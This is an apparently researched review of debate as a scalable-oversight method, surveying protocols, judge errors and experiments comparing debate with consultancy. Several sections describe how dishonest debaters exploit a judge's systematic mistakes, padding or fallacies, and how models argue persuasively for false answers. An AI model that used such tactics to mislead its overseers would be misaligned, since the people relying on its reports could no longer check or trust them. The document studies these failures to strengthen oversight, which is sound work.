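In another example with prime numbers, Alice claims that a number of about 300 digits is prime, when it is actually the product of two large primes. A quick test can show that the number isn't prime without finding either factor. Alice divides the possible factors into two ranges and says that neither contains a factor. Bob knows that she is wrong about one of the ranges, but he would have to find a factor to say which, and nobody knows a fast way to do that for large enough numbers. If he guesses, he has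 to guess correctly about 500 times in a row.

Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so Bob can be as capable as she is and still lose. In this example, the judge could run the quick test and ignore the debate. The problem is more serious when an AI system can recognize from long experience that an answer is wrong but can't break its reasons into steps that a judge could check.

The obvious rule changes don't work. If Bob can win just by insisting there is a flaw somewhere, a dishonest Bob will say the same about sound arguments. If the judge rejects every argument that is too long to check, many true answers will lose.

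### Rules that make the honest side's task easier

Irving and colleagues' theorem avoids this problem by giving the debaters unlimited computing power. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras dropped that assumption in 2023 with doubly-efficient debate. In its basic form, one debater, Alice, writes out her whole argument in steps that a person could judge. The other, Bob, points to a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that one. As *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* explains, the honest debater needs only a feasible amount of computation, and a dishonest one gains nothing from having vastly more.

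This works only if the full argument is short enough for Alice to write out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI system may reach an answer by a short calculation that would take far too many steps to put into a form people can judge. If the debaters instead break the question into parts and explore only some of them, the argument may again contain a flaw that neither can find.

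In 2025, the same three researchers proposed prover-estimator debate for such cases. Alice breaks her claim into smaller ones, and Bob estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then disputes one estimate as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. Bob therefore doesn't have to say where the flaw is. If one of 1,000 claims is false and nobody can tell which, he can give each a probability of 99.9 per cent.

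However, differences of a tenth of a percentage point then determine whether all 1,000 claims are true, and no human judge could check estimates that precisely. The protocol therefore works only for stable arguments, in which small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion. Its guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, and Bob's winning strategy may depend on Alice's in complicated ways.

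*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes the last two limitations. In its example, Alice says a statistical assumption is justified because most published papers on the subject support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and she says 66 of them do. If she is wrong about the majority, at least 17 of those 66 don't support it, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a false claim by checking one at random. If she says only 50 papers support the assumption, a single false claim could change the conclusion, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The new rules let Bob win by showing that Alice's argument is this sensitive to a single false claim.

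Li and colleagues measure sensitivity by a number ρ, such that Bob's chance of picking a false claim is at least 1/ρ. In the example, ρ is about 4 when Alice claims 66 papers and 50 when she claims 50 papers. If Alice has to defend each chosen claim with another set of claims, and this happens d times, Bob's chance of picking a false claim every time is at least 1/ρ^d.

With ρ at 4 and three levels, Bob's chance of exposing a false claim in a single debate could be as low as 1 in 64. One win for Alice might then multiply the odds that her claim is true by only 1.02, even though Bob played exactly as the theory recommends. Li and colleagues solve this by repeating the debate. A false claim has at most a 4 per cent chance of surviving 200 debates, so winning all 200 raises the odds that the claim is true at least 23-fold. This works because Bob draws new samples for each debate, unlike an attacker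 who repeats the same few tricks. With 99 claims in each set, the alternative of checking every claim at the bottom of the tree would mean checking about 970,000.

Under these rules, Bob doesn't have to be clever enough to find the flaw, but he does have to sample as the protocol requires. If he always picks the same few papers, Alice can put her false claims in the others and win every debate.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box that only answers questions. Arguments that depend on every detail therefore remain difficult. If K facts must all hold, ρ is K, so the conjunction in Kovařík and Carey's example counts as too sensitive when K is large. Li and colleagues consider this reasonable, since people should distrust an argument that relies on many fuzzy judgements and fails if any one of them is wrong.

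### Mistakes that a debater can steer towards

These protocols all rely on a judge for the final decision, and debaters may learn which questions the judge gets wrong. Suppose the judge in the prime-counting debate believes 91 is prime (it is 7 × 13) but is right about every other number. Alice can claim there are 82,026 primes below 1,048,576, which is one too many. Bob will trace her error to 91, where the judge will side with her. If Alice gives the correct total instead, a dishonest Bob can narrow the dispute to 91 and win. A single mistake in about a million numbers therefore lets the dishonest debater win from either side, however well the honest one plays.

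*Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) analyses this kind of exploitation. According to Carro and colleagues, the paper argues that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win. The judge therefore needs a low error rate even on the hardest claims a debater can steer the debate to, not just on average.

Human judges do make errors that a debater could exploit. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read one AI-written debate about a detective story and then name the culprit. In most of the debates, one side used a technique such as padding, jargon or a logical fallacy. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether that side was right or wrong. The effect might be smaller if both sides used such techniques. Liu and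 colleagues also kept only manipulations that had swayed at least one AI judge.

Kovařík and Carey suggest a simple way to check whether a debate is likely to favour the truth, which is to see how much the result changes when the debaters speak in the opposite order. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the side with the true answer spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. This gap is worrying, but speaking order may not explain all of it. There were only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so the stories in which the truth came first may have been easier.

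Even a correct verdict doesn't rule out manipulation. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a debater who makes only true statements can still choose them to influence how the judge interprets the evidence.

The UK AI Security Institute's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* considers how to protect a debate against a judge's mistakes without knowing where they are. It assumes the judge is wrong on at most a small share ε of questions. Bob may overwrite the judge's answers on up to that share, so Alice can win only if her argument would survive that many errors. An exact count of the primes in some range would not survive one changed answer, but the claim that there are fewer than 100,000 could.

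This analysis assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. It also requires deciding which questions ε covers, because a judge may be wrong about very few of the questions people normally ask but about most of those skilled debaters would choose. A reader of the proposal raised the opposite concern, that Bob might use his whole allowance on the few answers that matter to one debate. He would then beat true claims as easily as false ones, so his wins would not be evidence against a claim.

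Voudouris and colleagues suggest a jury of varied judges as another remedy. The classic argument for juries is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that each juror is more likely than not to be right and that the jurors judge independently (List and Pettit 2003, *An Epistemic Free-Riding Problem?*). The table shows how often a majority of independent jurors is right, whether or not they meet the first assumption.

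| Jurors | Each is right 60% of the time | Each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

A dishonest debater will look for questions like those in the last column, where adding jurors makes the verdict worse. Jurors are also less useful when they make the same mistakes. By a formula in *SLMJury* (2026), seven jurors whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 reduce random variation less than two independent jurors would.

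Varied judges are less likely to share a mistake. If three judges are each wrong about 1 per cent of numbers, and their mistakes are unrelated, at least two of them will be wrong on only 0.03 per cent of numbers. In the prime-counting debate, a majority would still rule the wrong way on about 310 numbers. Alice needs to find only one of these, although that would be harder than finding one of a single judge's mistakes.

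## Experiments with unequal debaters

Adding jurors does little to help a true answer whose defender argues badly. Debate theory avoids this problem by assuming that both sides argue as well as possible, but the debaters available for experiments vary widely in skill. Experimenters match strong debaters against weak ones mainly to rate them. To measure how often a judge finds the truth, they usually have each debater argue against a copy of itself. Their best-known results therefore concern equal opponents, and readers have to calculate for themselves what a win over a weaker debater shows.

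### Twenty debaters and their copies

Khan and colleagues ran the first large test with language models on both sides. The debates were about short stories hidden from the judge, GPT-4-Turbo. The researchers built 20 debaters from four models: GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and Claude 1.3. Some debaters used best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N versions of an argument and a second model picks the most persuasive. Others revised their arguments after reading a critic's comments. Each debater faced four others, usually ones with similar records, on 291 questions, and argued for both answers to every question.

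The best-of-N step used a very weak opponent. The model that picked the best version of an argument compared each one with a fixed reply, which said only that the other answer was the best choice and that the opponent was wrong. In one example, the model gave the debater's answer a 99.98 per cent chance of being correct after reading one version and 95.4 per cent after another. Both versions beat the fixed reply, so counting wins would have ranked them equal, but the probabilities showed which was more persuasive. Debaters that chose from more versions also generally earned higher ratings against real opponents, up to about 16 versions. A weak opponent can therefore be useful for ranking arguments if the judge gives a probability as well as a verdict.

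Khan and colleagues gave each debater two ratings, one for arguing correct answers and one for arguing wrong ones. To predict how often the correct side wins, Elo's formula uses the correct-answer rating of the debater on that side and the wrong-answer rating of its opponent. The difference in points between a debater's two ratings is its truth advantage. Debaters were more persuasive when arguing for the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for those with higher overall ratings.

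The researchers then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on a separate set of questions. The judge was right more often when the debaters had higher ratings. The main results also come from debates between two copies of the same model, GPT-4-Turbo, with each copy choosing from 16 versions of its arguments. Human judges picked the correct answer 88 per cent of the time, and a GPT-4-Turbo judge did so 76 per cent of the time. Without any arguments, the humans were right 60 per cent of the time and the model 48 per cent.

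These figures are good evidence that a debate between equally skilled debaters can help a judge who hasn't read the story, but they don't show that a weak debater arguing for the correct answer can beat a strong one arguing for a wrong answer.

Matched debaters can also both be weak. Human judges were right less often when they read debates between two copies of Claude 2.1 or two copies of GPT-3.5 than in any of the experiments with GPT-4 models, where accuracy ranged from 86 to 92 per cent. The two weaker debaters gave very similar results, even though model judges had rated them 139 points apart. Ratings from one kind of judge may therefore poorly predict how unequal two debaters will seem to another kind of judge.

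### What a win over a weaker debater is worth

The rating formula can be used to estimate how often the correct side wins when the debaters are unequal. Suppose every debater has a truth advantage of 100 points, meaning it is rated 50 points above its average when it has the correct answer and 50 below when it has the wrong one. When the debaters are equally strong, the correct side wins 64 per cent of the time. This falls to 36 per cent if the debater with the wrong answer is 200 points stronger, and rises to 85 per cent if that debater is 200 points weaker.

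The next table starts from even odds about which debater has the correct answer. An upset is a win by the weaker debater.

| Gap in average rating | Correct side wins when stronger | Correct side wins when weaker | Winner is right, after a win by the stronger | Winner is right, after an upset | Judge accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 64% | 64% | 64% | 64% |
| 200 | 85% | 36% | 57% | 70% | 60% |
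| 400 | 95% | 15% | 53% | 74% | 55% |
| 800 | 99% | 2% | 50% | 76% | 51% |

With a gap of 200 points, the stronger debater wins 85 per cent of its debates when it is right and 64 per cent when it is wrong, so its win has a likelihood ratio of only 1.33. The weaker debater wins 36 per cent of the time when it is right and 15 per cent when it is wrong, which gives an upset a ratio of 2.4. The ratio for an upset never exceeds 3.2, however large the gap, so an upset can't raise the probability that the weaker debater is right from 50 per cent to more than 76 per cent.

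A gap of 200 points is realistic. In Khan and colleagues' data, GPT-4-Turbo was rated 201 points above GPT-3.5, averaged over three model judges, when both chose from 16 versions. It is unrealistic to assume that all debaters have the same truth advantage, but this doesn't affect the result, which depends only on the average of the two debaters' advantages. The table would be the same if the stronger debater had an advantage of 150 points and the weaker one had 50.

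A large truth advantage partly protects the judge's accuracy against a mismatch between debaters. Accuracy of 76 per cent between equally skilled debaters corresponds to a truth advantage of about 200 points. With that advantage, a 200-point skill gap would reduce the judge's accuracy to 70 per cent. The winner's answer would be 65 per cent likely to be correct if the stronger debater won, and 85 per cent likely if the weaker one did. For the human judges, whose 88 per cent accuracy corresponds to nearly 350 points, the same gap would lower accuracy only to about 83 per cent.

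Khan and colleagues' appendix lists the actual results of the 40 pairings. These are averages over both answers, so they don't show how often each debater won when it was right, but they do limit how many of its wins could have been for the correct answer. GPT-4-Turbo, choosing from 32 versions, won 81.9 per cent of its debates with a GPT-3.5 model that chose from eight. It had the correct answer in half of the debates, so even if it won all of those, they would make up only 61 per cent of its wins (50 divided by 81.9). This limit doesn't depend on the rating formula.

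| Stronger debater | Weaker debater | Stronger one's win rate | Greatest possible share of its wins with the correct answer | Share if the truth advantage is 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo, 16 versions | GPT-4-Turbo, 32 versions | 50.5% | 99% | 64% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, 16 versions | Claude 2.1, 16 versions | 53.5% | 93% | 63% |
| Claude 2.1, 4 versions and a critic | GPT-3.5, 16 versions | 72.5% | 69% | 58% |
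| GPT-4-Turbo, 32 versions | GPT-3.5, 8 versions | 81.9% | 61% | 55% |
| Claude 2.1, with a critic | GPT-3.5, 1 version | 86.5% | 58% | 54% |

The judge's overall accuracy is also limited. In the fourth pairing, it could have been 68 per cent at most, if the judge was right in every debate where GPT-4-Turbo had the correct answer (50 per cent of the total) and in every debate that GPT-3.5 won (another 18.1 per cent). Claude 2.1 was much better than GPT-3.5 at arguing, but its win in the last row was almost no evidence of which answer was right.

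How unequal two debaters look also depends on the judge. In the same debates between GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5, GPT-4-Turbo won 74.7 per cent of the time when Claude 2.1 judged and 69.6 per cent when GPT-3.5 judged. The implied rating gap was 262 points with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, 188 with Claude 2.1 and 144 with GPT-3.5. Khan and colleagues found that weaker judges are worse at telling good arguments from bad and are right less often. The contest therefore looks closer partly because the judge misses the difference, so the weaker judges' verdicts aren't better evidence.

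### Weak arguments for the right answer

Debaters with equal ratings can still be unequal on a particular question. Khan and colleagues read all the debates in which a human judge chose wrongly, about 12 per cent of the total. In 67 per cent of these, the debater defending the correct answer chose its quotations badly, often leaving out a passage from the story that proved its answer or refuted its opponent. In 26 per cent, it did not respond adequately to its opponent's arguments. (A debate could have more than one fault.) The false answer faced a weak opponent on these questions, even though both debaters were copies of the same model.

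*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* reports the same weakness among skilled people. Its 19 participants, who took turns as debaters and judges, included 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team. They debated similar questions about stories hidden from the judge, who could ask questions and decide when to end the debate. Each debater's score depended on the final probability the judge gave their answer. Separate leaderboards for the correct and incorrect sides gave debaters arguing for the wrong answer a reason to try hard.

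The judges were right in 84 per cent of 154 debates. In 46 per cent of the wrong verdicts, the honest debater had left out important evidence. The researchers expect more skilled debaters to make this mistake less often, which would raise accuracy, but they acknowledge that such debaters would also be better at lying.

They then replaced the human debaters with GPT-4. Judges were right in 78 per cent of 87 debates, and chance could easily explain the difference from the human debates. But GPT-4 was clearly a worse debater. It supplied less than half as much new quoted text per round as people did, and 35 per cent of what it quoted was repetition, compared with 3 per cent for people. Judges also rated it lower for engaging with its opponent's arguments. If both debaters fail to find the evidence, the judge may have to guess, even when the debaters are evenly matched.

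The opposite error is harder to detect. If the liars missed a strategy that would have fooled the judge, or gave up too soon, the figure of 84 per cent is too high. The researchers raise this possibility but say they couldn't check it, because they would have had to invent a better lie for each debate, then guess whether the honest debater would have refuted it and whether the judge would have believed it.

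### Practice against a copy

Training may improve the debaters on both sides. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael began with Llama 3 8B, a small open model. They trained it to imitate debates by people and by GPT-4, then had it practise against itself. At each turn, the model wrote two alternative speeches, and the debate continued from both. At the end, a version of GPT-4-Turbo trained as a judge rated its confidence in each side. The model learned to prefer the speech that made the judge more confident in the model's answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

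The fully trained debater won 82.5 per cent of its debates against the version that had only imitated others. But when each version debated a copy of itself, the judge was only 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debater. This increase is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small compared with the improvement in win rate.

The difference arises because, when a debater meets its own copy, the debater arguing for the wrong answer has the same new skill, so accuracy rises only if training helps the correct side more. Accuracy averaged 77 per cent across all stages of training, and near that level 4 percentage points correspond to about 40 points of truth advantage. A win rate of 82.5 per cent implies a lead of about 270 points. That lead is somewhat inflated, because Arnesen and colleagues counted a win when a model did better over both sides of a question combined.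 Even so, much of what the model learned probably helped it argue for either answer.

Some of the new habits helped the judge. The trained debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story as the version it started from. Its improvement also carried over to a second judge, GPT-4o, which was not used in training. Across successive versions of the debater, win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98, compared with only 0.51 for models that had practised persuading the judge without an opponent. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that these models learned tricks that worked on one judge, whereas an opponent's arguments make an unsupported claim easier to notice.

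The experiment provides little evidence that debaters help the judge by refuting each other. In one comparison, the judge read speeches for each answer, written by models that had not seen the other side's case. Accuracy was 75 per cent, only 2 points lower than in the debates. The judge was also as accurate after debates with one speech per side, where nobody could reply, as after debates with two. Khan and colleagues similarly found that their model judges did best after only one or two rounds.

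The debaters in these experiments seem to have helped mainly by finding evidence for their own answers. Irving and colleagues based their hopes for debate on refutation, so the experiments test their central premise less directly than a reader might infer from the accuracy figures. A debater who is good at finding evidence but poor at spotting errors might do well on these stories and badly in a debate about a long proof.

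### Whether better debaters keep helping the judge

Khan and colleagues' trend is encouraging because it suggests that debate will work better as models improve. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* found a similar trend in its debater ratings on reading questions, but Arnesen and colleagues note that it did not find one on other kinds of task. Arnesen and colleagues also consider the direction of the original trend unclear among Khan and colleagues' strongest debaters, which were all at about GPT-4's level. A trend across a wide range of skill may come mostly from the weakest debaters.

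This concern applies particularly to *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, in which Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) improved a model's debating by changing only its instructions. They began with 35 strategies in seven families, including rationality, emotional appeal and deception. After each tournament, they discarded the lower-rated half of each family and had a model write variations on the rest. In a family called Inept, they instead kept the worst strategies and discarded the best.

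The inept debaters served as a kind of positive control. Their average rating stayed below 300, while that of the rationality family rose above 750, so the ratings evidently distinguished bad debating. For a 7-billion-parameter model, a strategy's rating had a 0.89 correlation with the judge's accuracy when two copies of that strategy debated. But the test used only ten questions, and the correlation covered all seven families, so the deliberately inept strategies could account for much of it. It is weak evidence about how the judge's accuracy changes when good debaters become excellent. Deception also overtook rationality in the last two of the 20 generations, so the most persuasive family at the end was not the one most obviously suited to finding the truth.

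In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) compared how much a better judge and better debaters each matter. They treated debate as a game that the judge wins by picking the correct answer and the debating model wins otherwise. They gave each model separate ratings as a judge and as a debater, then compared these with its Chatbot Arena rating, their measure of general ability. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, judge ratings rose with general ability while debater ratings stayed flat. The pattern was similar on hidden-story questions and a test of logical deduction, but both ratings were mostly flat on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

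Engels and colleagues say the flat line is expected because debate is adversarial. One rating covers both debaters, so a more capable model produces both a better liar and a better opponent for the liar, and these improvements can cancel out. This would reassure anyone who fears that persuasive models will overwhelm a judge, but it is less encouraging than Khan and colleagues' result. If the truth advantage grew with ability, the judge would be right more often and the debaters' rating would fall. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because they used different questions and different measures of skill, but together they suggest that improving the judge is more likely to help than improving the debaters.

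Neither result applies when only one side improves. If a developer's newest model argues for an answer and an older model opposes it, nothing offsets the newer model's improvement, and the gap between the two models has the effect shown in the first table.

### Liars that would rather tell the truth

In all these experiments, the debater assigned the wrong answer may have been weaker than its rating suggests. Khan and colleagues' models, whose training favoured honesty, often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer, even when told not to. These concessions made the judge's decision easy.

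A few concessions could noticeably raise the measured accuracy. Suppose the liar concedes 20 per cent of debates and the correct side wins 70 per cent of the others. The judge will be right 76 per cent of the time. Taken at face value, that figure implies a likelihood ratio of 3.2 for a win between equals, but the ratio would be 2.3 if the liar never conceded. Measured in rating points, about a quarter of the apparent truth advantage would come from the concessions.

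Khan and colleagues tried to reduce how often debaters conceded when defending wrong answers. They chose wrong answers that readers of the story had found tempting, because models conceded less when they could find quotations to support their side. They also refined their instructions using ratings for both sides rather than the judge's accuracy, since a debater that concedes loses rating points. When they gave the debater defending the wrong answer advice on how to deceive, the judge became more accurate, usually because the debater admitted that its answer was wrong. On MMLU and similar tests of knowledge, where a false answer is harder to defend, rewording the instructions didn't solve the problem.

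The tool that marked genuine quotations also constrained the dishonest debater. Accuracy fell when Khan and colleagues removed quotations and left only arguments, and it rose when they allowed only quotations. Part of the advantage of arguing for the truth therefore came from the tool, and that advantage might be smaller in debates on subjects without similarly checkable evidence.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* included consultancies, in which one consultant argues alone for an answer. Judges believed human consultants who argued for a wrong answer 40 per cent of the time, but believed GPT-4, which was reluctant to lie, only 13 per cent of the time. They rejected 87 per cent of GPT-4's false answers and accepted 74 per cent of its true ones. The researchers think a badly told lie gave judges a clear signal, whereas an honest but unskilled consultant left them in doubt. Testing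 the judges only against GPT-4 would have greatly overestimated their resistance to deception.

Khan and colleagues have some evidence that the truth advantage doesn't come only from models being bad at lying. When consultants chose from more versions of their arguments, they improved more at defending wrong answers than right ones, which suggests that the method brought out an ability to deceive that the models didn't normally use. If reluctance to lie were the only source of the truth advantage, the same method should have reduced the advantage in debates, but it increased it. This is a good argument, but picking the best of 16 or 32 attempts by a model that leans towards honesty differs from training a model to deceive. Khan and colleagues leave open whether debate would work with deceptive models.

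### Arguing against one's own beliefs

A debater may also argue for a correct answer it believes is wrong, or for a wrong answer it believes is right. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) separated belief from truth by using questions with no agreed answer, most of them moral dilemmas. They asked four models each question repeatedly and in different words, and kept the 145 questions that every model answered consistently. The models then debated one another before a weaker judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The debaters were clearly unequal, with OpenAI's o3 winning more than 70 per cent of its debates when both sides wrote simultaneously and Gemini 2.0 Flash doing worst.

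All four models had higher ratings when arguing for what they believed, which fits the idea that models argue poorly for views they reject. But when GPT-5 compared individual arguments by the same model, without knowing that model's beliefs, it usually judged the ones against those beliefs clearer and more relevant.

The judge's own opinions may explain both results. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, tended to choose the same answer to a question regardless of which debater argued for it, and did so in about 85 per cent of judgements when the debaters wrote simultaneously. If it shared the debaters' beliefs, they would win more often when defending those beliefs, even if they argued no better. Carro and colleagues conclude that the judge's prior beliefs probably mattered a great deal. Because the questions had no correct answers, the experiment can't show how much a debater's sincerity helps a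 judge find the truth.

The study also shows how a mismatch can hide a judge's bias. When the debaters took turns, the judge strongly favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings. The exception was o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the strongest debater against the weakest. Each model spoke second in half the debates, so if o3 usually won from either position, the second speaker would win about half the time even if the judge was biased. A tester who used only that pairing might have concluded that speaking order didn't matter.

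### Persuasion without an opponent

A debate is most unequal when one side has no debater. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 questions about physics, probability and similar subjects, then discuss five of them with a language model. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for, often the wrong one, and nobody but the participant argued against it.

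Jones and colleagues found little sign of a truth advantage. The models were more persuasive with true answers only when participants had been very confident in their own answer beforehand. Perhaps a confident person already has some of the counterarguments that an opponent would provide. Participants who never learned the correct answers also did not learn which models to trust. Models that had argued for the wrong answer in every earlier conversation persuaded them 48 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for models that had always been right.

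The choice of questions may have made the advantage of arguing for the truth look smaller than it is. Jones and colleagues wanted questions that people found difficult, and in a preliminary test people got only 47 per cent right, slightly worse than guessing. A participant's own reasoning would therefore often have supported the model's false answer. Even so, the models lied far more convincingly than GPT-4 did as a consultant in 2023. The two results are not directly comparable, because the earlier judges could ask for quotations from a story, which made a lie easier to catch. But a debate experiment that relies on a model's tendency not to lie may give quite different results with a newer model.

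## Weak critics and weak comparison methods in debate studies

A method of supervision can also look good because it was compared with a weak one. In 2018, Irving and colleagues had two agents reveal small parts of an image to a judge, and compared this with revealing parts at random. Almost any sensible way of choosing the parts should beat random choice. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* describes a new version of the experiment with a stronger comparison, a single agent that has the same selection budget as the debaters.

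Most studies of debate between language models compare it with consultancy. How hard consultancy is to beat depends largely on who chooses the answer the consultant argues for.

### Debate against consultancy and direct answering

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* reports an unusually broad comparison that took about five million model calls. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind used 128 questions from each of nine tasks. In three tasks, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. In the other six, the judge could see everything the debaters could. Those six covered mathematics, logic, science, common misconceptions, general knowledge and questions with pictures. In the main comparison, Gemini 1.5 Pro was always the debater or consultant, and the judges were the same model and three weaker ones.

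Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on all nine tasks. The results were mixed when debate was compared with direct answering, where the judge gets no help. The table leaves out the picture questions, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge and which showed no clear difference.

| Judge | Debate against direct answering, text hidden from the judge | Debate against direct answering, nothing hidden |
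|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Slightly better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same as the debaters) | Better | Worse |

Direct answering is a weak comparison when the judge can't see the text, because the judge often has to guess. All four judges did better when given the text than they had after a debate. The last column, especially its two middle rows, is the fairest test of whether debate makes up for a judge's lack of ability, and the benefit there was small or absent.

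The researchers say consultancy is probably "a weak baseline to beat", because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. They chose this setup to imitate the worst case of training on human feedback, in which people can't tell right answers from wrong ones. Direct answering, by contrast, may have had an unfair advantage, since developers routinely train and test models on answering questions but seldom on judging debates.

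Stronger debaters made only a small difference to the judge's accuracy. The researchers used 512 one-speech debates to rate five debaters, all of which were more persuasive when arguing for the correct answer. On the hidden-text tasks, judges were somewhat more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings. On the text-only tasks with nothing hidden, the debaters' ratings and the judge's accuracy both varied little. Letting Gemini 1.5 Pro choose the best of four speeches raised its rating without clearly raising the judge's accuracy, and three rounds of debate were no better than one.

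### Letting the consultant choose its answer

In *Open consultancy* (2024), Fabien Roger proposed a stronger method to compare debate against. The consultant chooses which answer to defend, and developers train it to be as convincing as possible. If true answers are easier to defend, this training should push even a deceptive consultant towards the truth.

Roger thinks open consultancy could sometimes beat debate. Suppose a judge's reaction to any single argument is mostly random, but arguments for true answers do slightly better on average. In a debate, the wrong side would win nearly half the time, but a consultant that had learned the averages would choose the true answer every time. The example assumes that the consultant can't predict the randomness and that the judge gains nothing from seeing both arguments side by side.

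In reply to the post, one debate researcher explained that assigning answers at random shows how much a judge learns from each method. If a consultant is right 90 per cent of the time, a judge can be right just as often by always agreeing, without supervising the consultant. Another researcher doubted that true answers are more convincing when nobody argues against them. A non-expert might accept a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational, and training could then reward a lie. This objection seems more serious, because Roger's argument depends on true answers being more convincing even without an opponent.

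Kenton's 2024 study also tested a version of open consultancy, without the training. The researchers kept only the consultancies in which the model defended the answer it would have chosen on its own. They compared these with open debate, in which one debater defends the model's own answer and the other opposes it. Debate lost its earlier lead in this comparison. Judges were more accurate with consultancy on the hidden-text tasks and about equally accurate with the two methods on the others.

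Debate was still much better at exposing mistakes. When the model chose a wrong answer, judges rejected it far more often if an opponent argued against it. Debate can be less accurate overall and still provide better evidence. Suppose, for example, that the model is right about 90 per cent of questions.

| | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts the model's answer when it is right | 90% | 80% |
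| Judge rejects the model's answer when it is wrong | 20% | 60% |
| Judge's accuracy if a coin toss decides the consultant's answer | 55% | 78% |
| Judge's accuracy if the model chooses its answer | 83% | 78% |
| Likelihood ratio when the judge accepts the model's answer | 1.1 | 2.0 |

Debate's accuracy stays at 78 per cent because both answers have a defender either way. Consultancy's accuracy rises from 55 to 83 per cent, although neither the judge nor the consultant has become more able. But the judge's approval after a consultancy is almost no evidence that an answer is right, and a reader who accepted all the model's answers without a judge would be right 90 per cent of the time. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor way to compare the two methods when the model is usually right.

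### When a critic helps the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, published in May 2026, uses open consultancy as its main comparison. A stronger model (the proposer) solves a problem, and a weaker one judges whether the solution is correct. In the debates, a second copy of the stronger model acts as a critic and may agree or disagree with the solution. The problems come from programming contests and from ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles about patterns in coloured grids.

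The researchers scored the judge by macro-F1, which averages how well it identifies correct solutions and wrong ones. If 61 per cent of solutions are correct, a judge who approves everything is 61 per cent accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 38. The last two columns of the table show the share of the judge's right verdicts for which it had checked the solution itself.

| Proposer and critic / judge | Problems | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
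|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Chance could easily explain the last two gains. The first gain shrank to 7.3 points when the judge got simpler instructions, which raised the consultancy score and barely changed the debate score. Part of the original gain therefore came from instructions that lowered the consultancy score.

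Debate helped only when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones and the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to check. In the last two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised what the critic had said. In the other three, most of the benefit came from rejecting wrong solutions, and rebuttals added nothing to the benefit from the critic's opening statement.

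A weak critic can give false assurance because it often endorses wrong solutions. Suppose a critic endorses 95 per cent of correct solutions and 85 per cent of wrong ones. Its endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 1.1 and should raise a judge's confidence in a solution from 50 to 53 per cent. If the judge thinks the critic would endorse only 30 per cent of wrong solutions, that confidence will rise to 76 per cent instead. The judge may also stop checking, as the gpt-oss judge usually did, so that both approve a solution that only the weak critic has examined. A critic that objects wrongly does a different kind of harm, because it persuades the judge to reject a correct solution.

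The researchers call their two conditions a hypothesis rather than a law because they tested only five pairings. An explanation unrelated to the results would still pick the right three of the five pairings one time in ten. They also considered two other explanations, the judge's general ability and the gap between a model's skill at solving problems and at checking solutions. With three such explanations, all unrelated to the results and to each other, the chance that at least one fitted would be 27 per cent. The judges' behaviour makes the hypothesis more plausible than these odds alone would, because it shows how a weak critic could fail to help.

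A June follow-up, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), adds mathematics and also reports results when the judge saw only the solution, with no further argument. This was a stronger baseline than full consultancy on all three mathematics pairings.

| Mathematics pairing | Macro-F1 gain over full consultancy | Macro-F1 gain over the solution alone | Accuracy gain over full consultancy |
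|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 15.5 | 4.9 | 2.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 6.4 | −0.4 | 5.0 |
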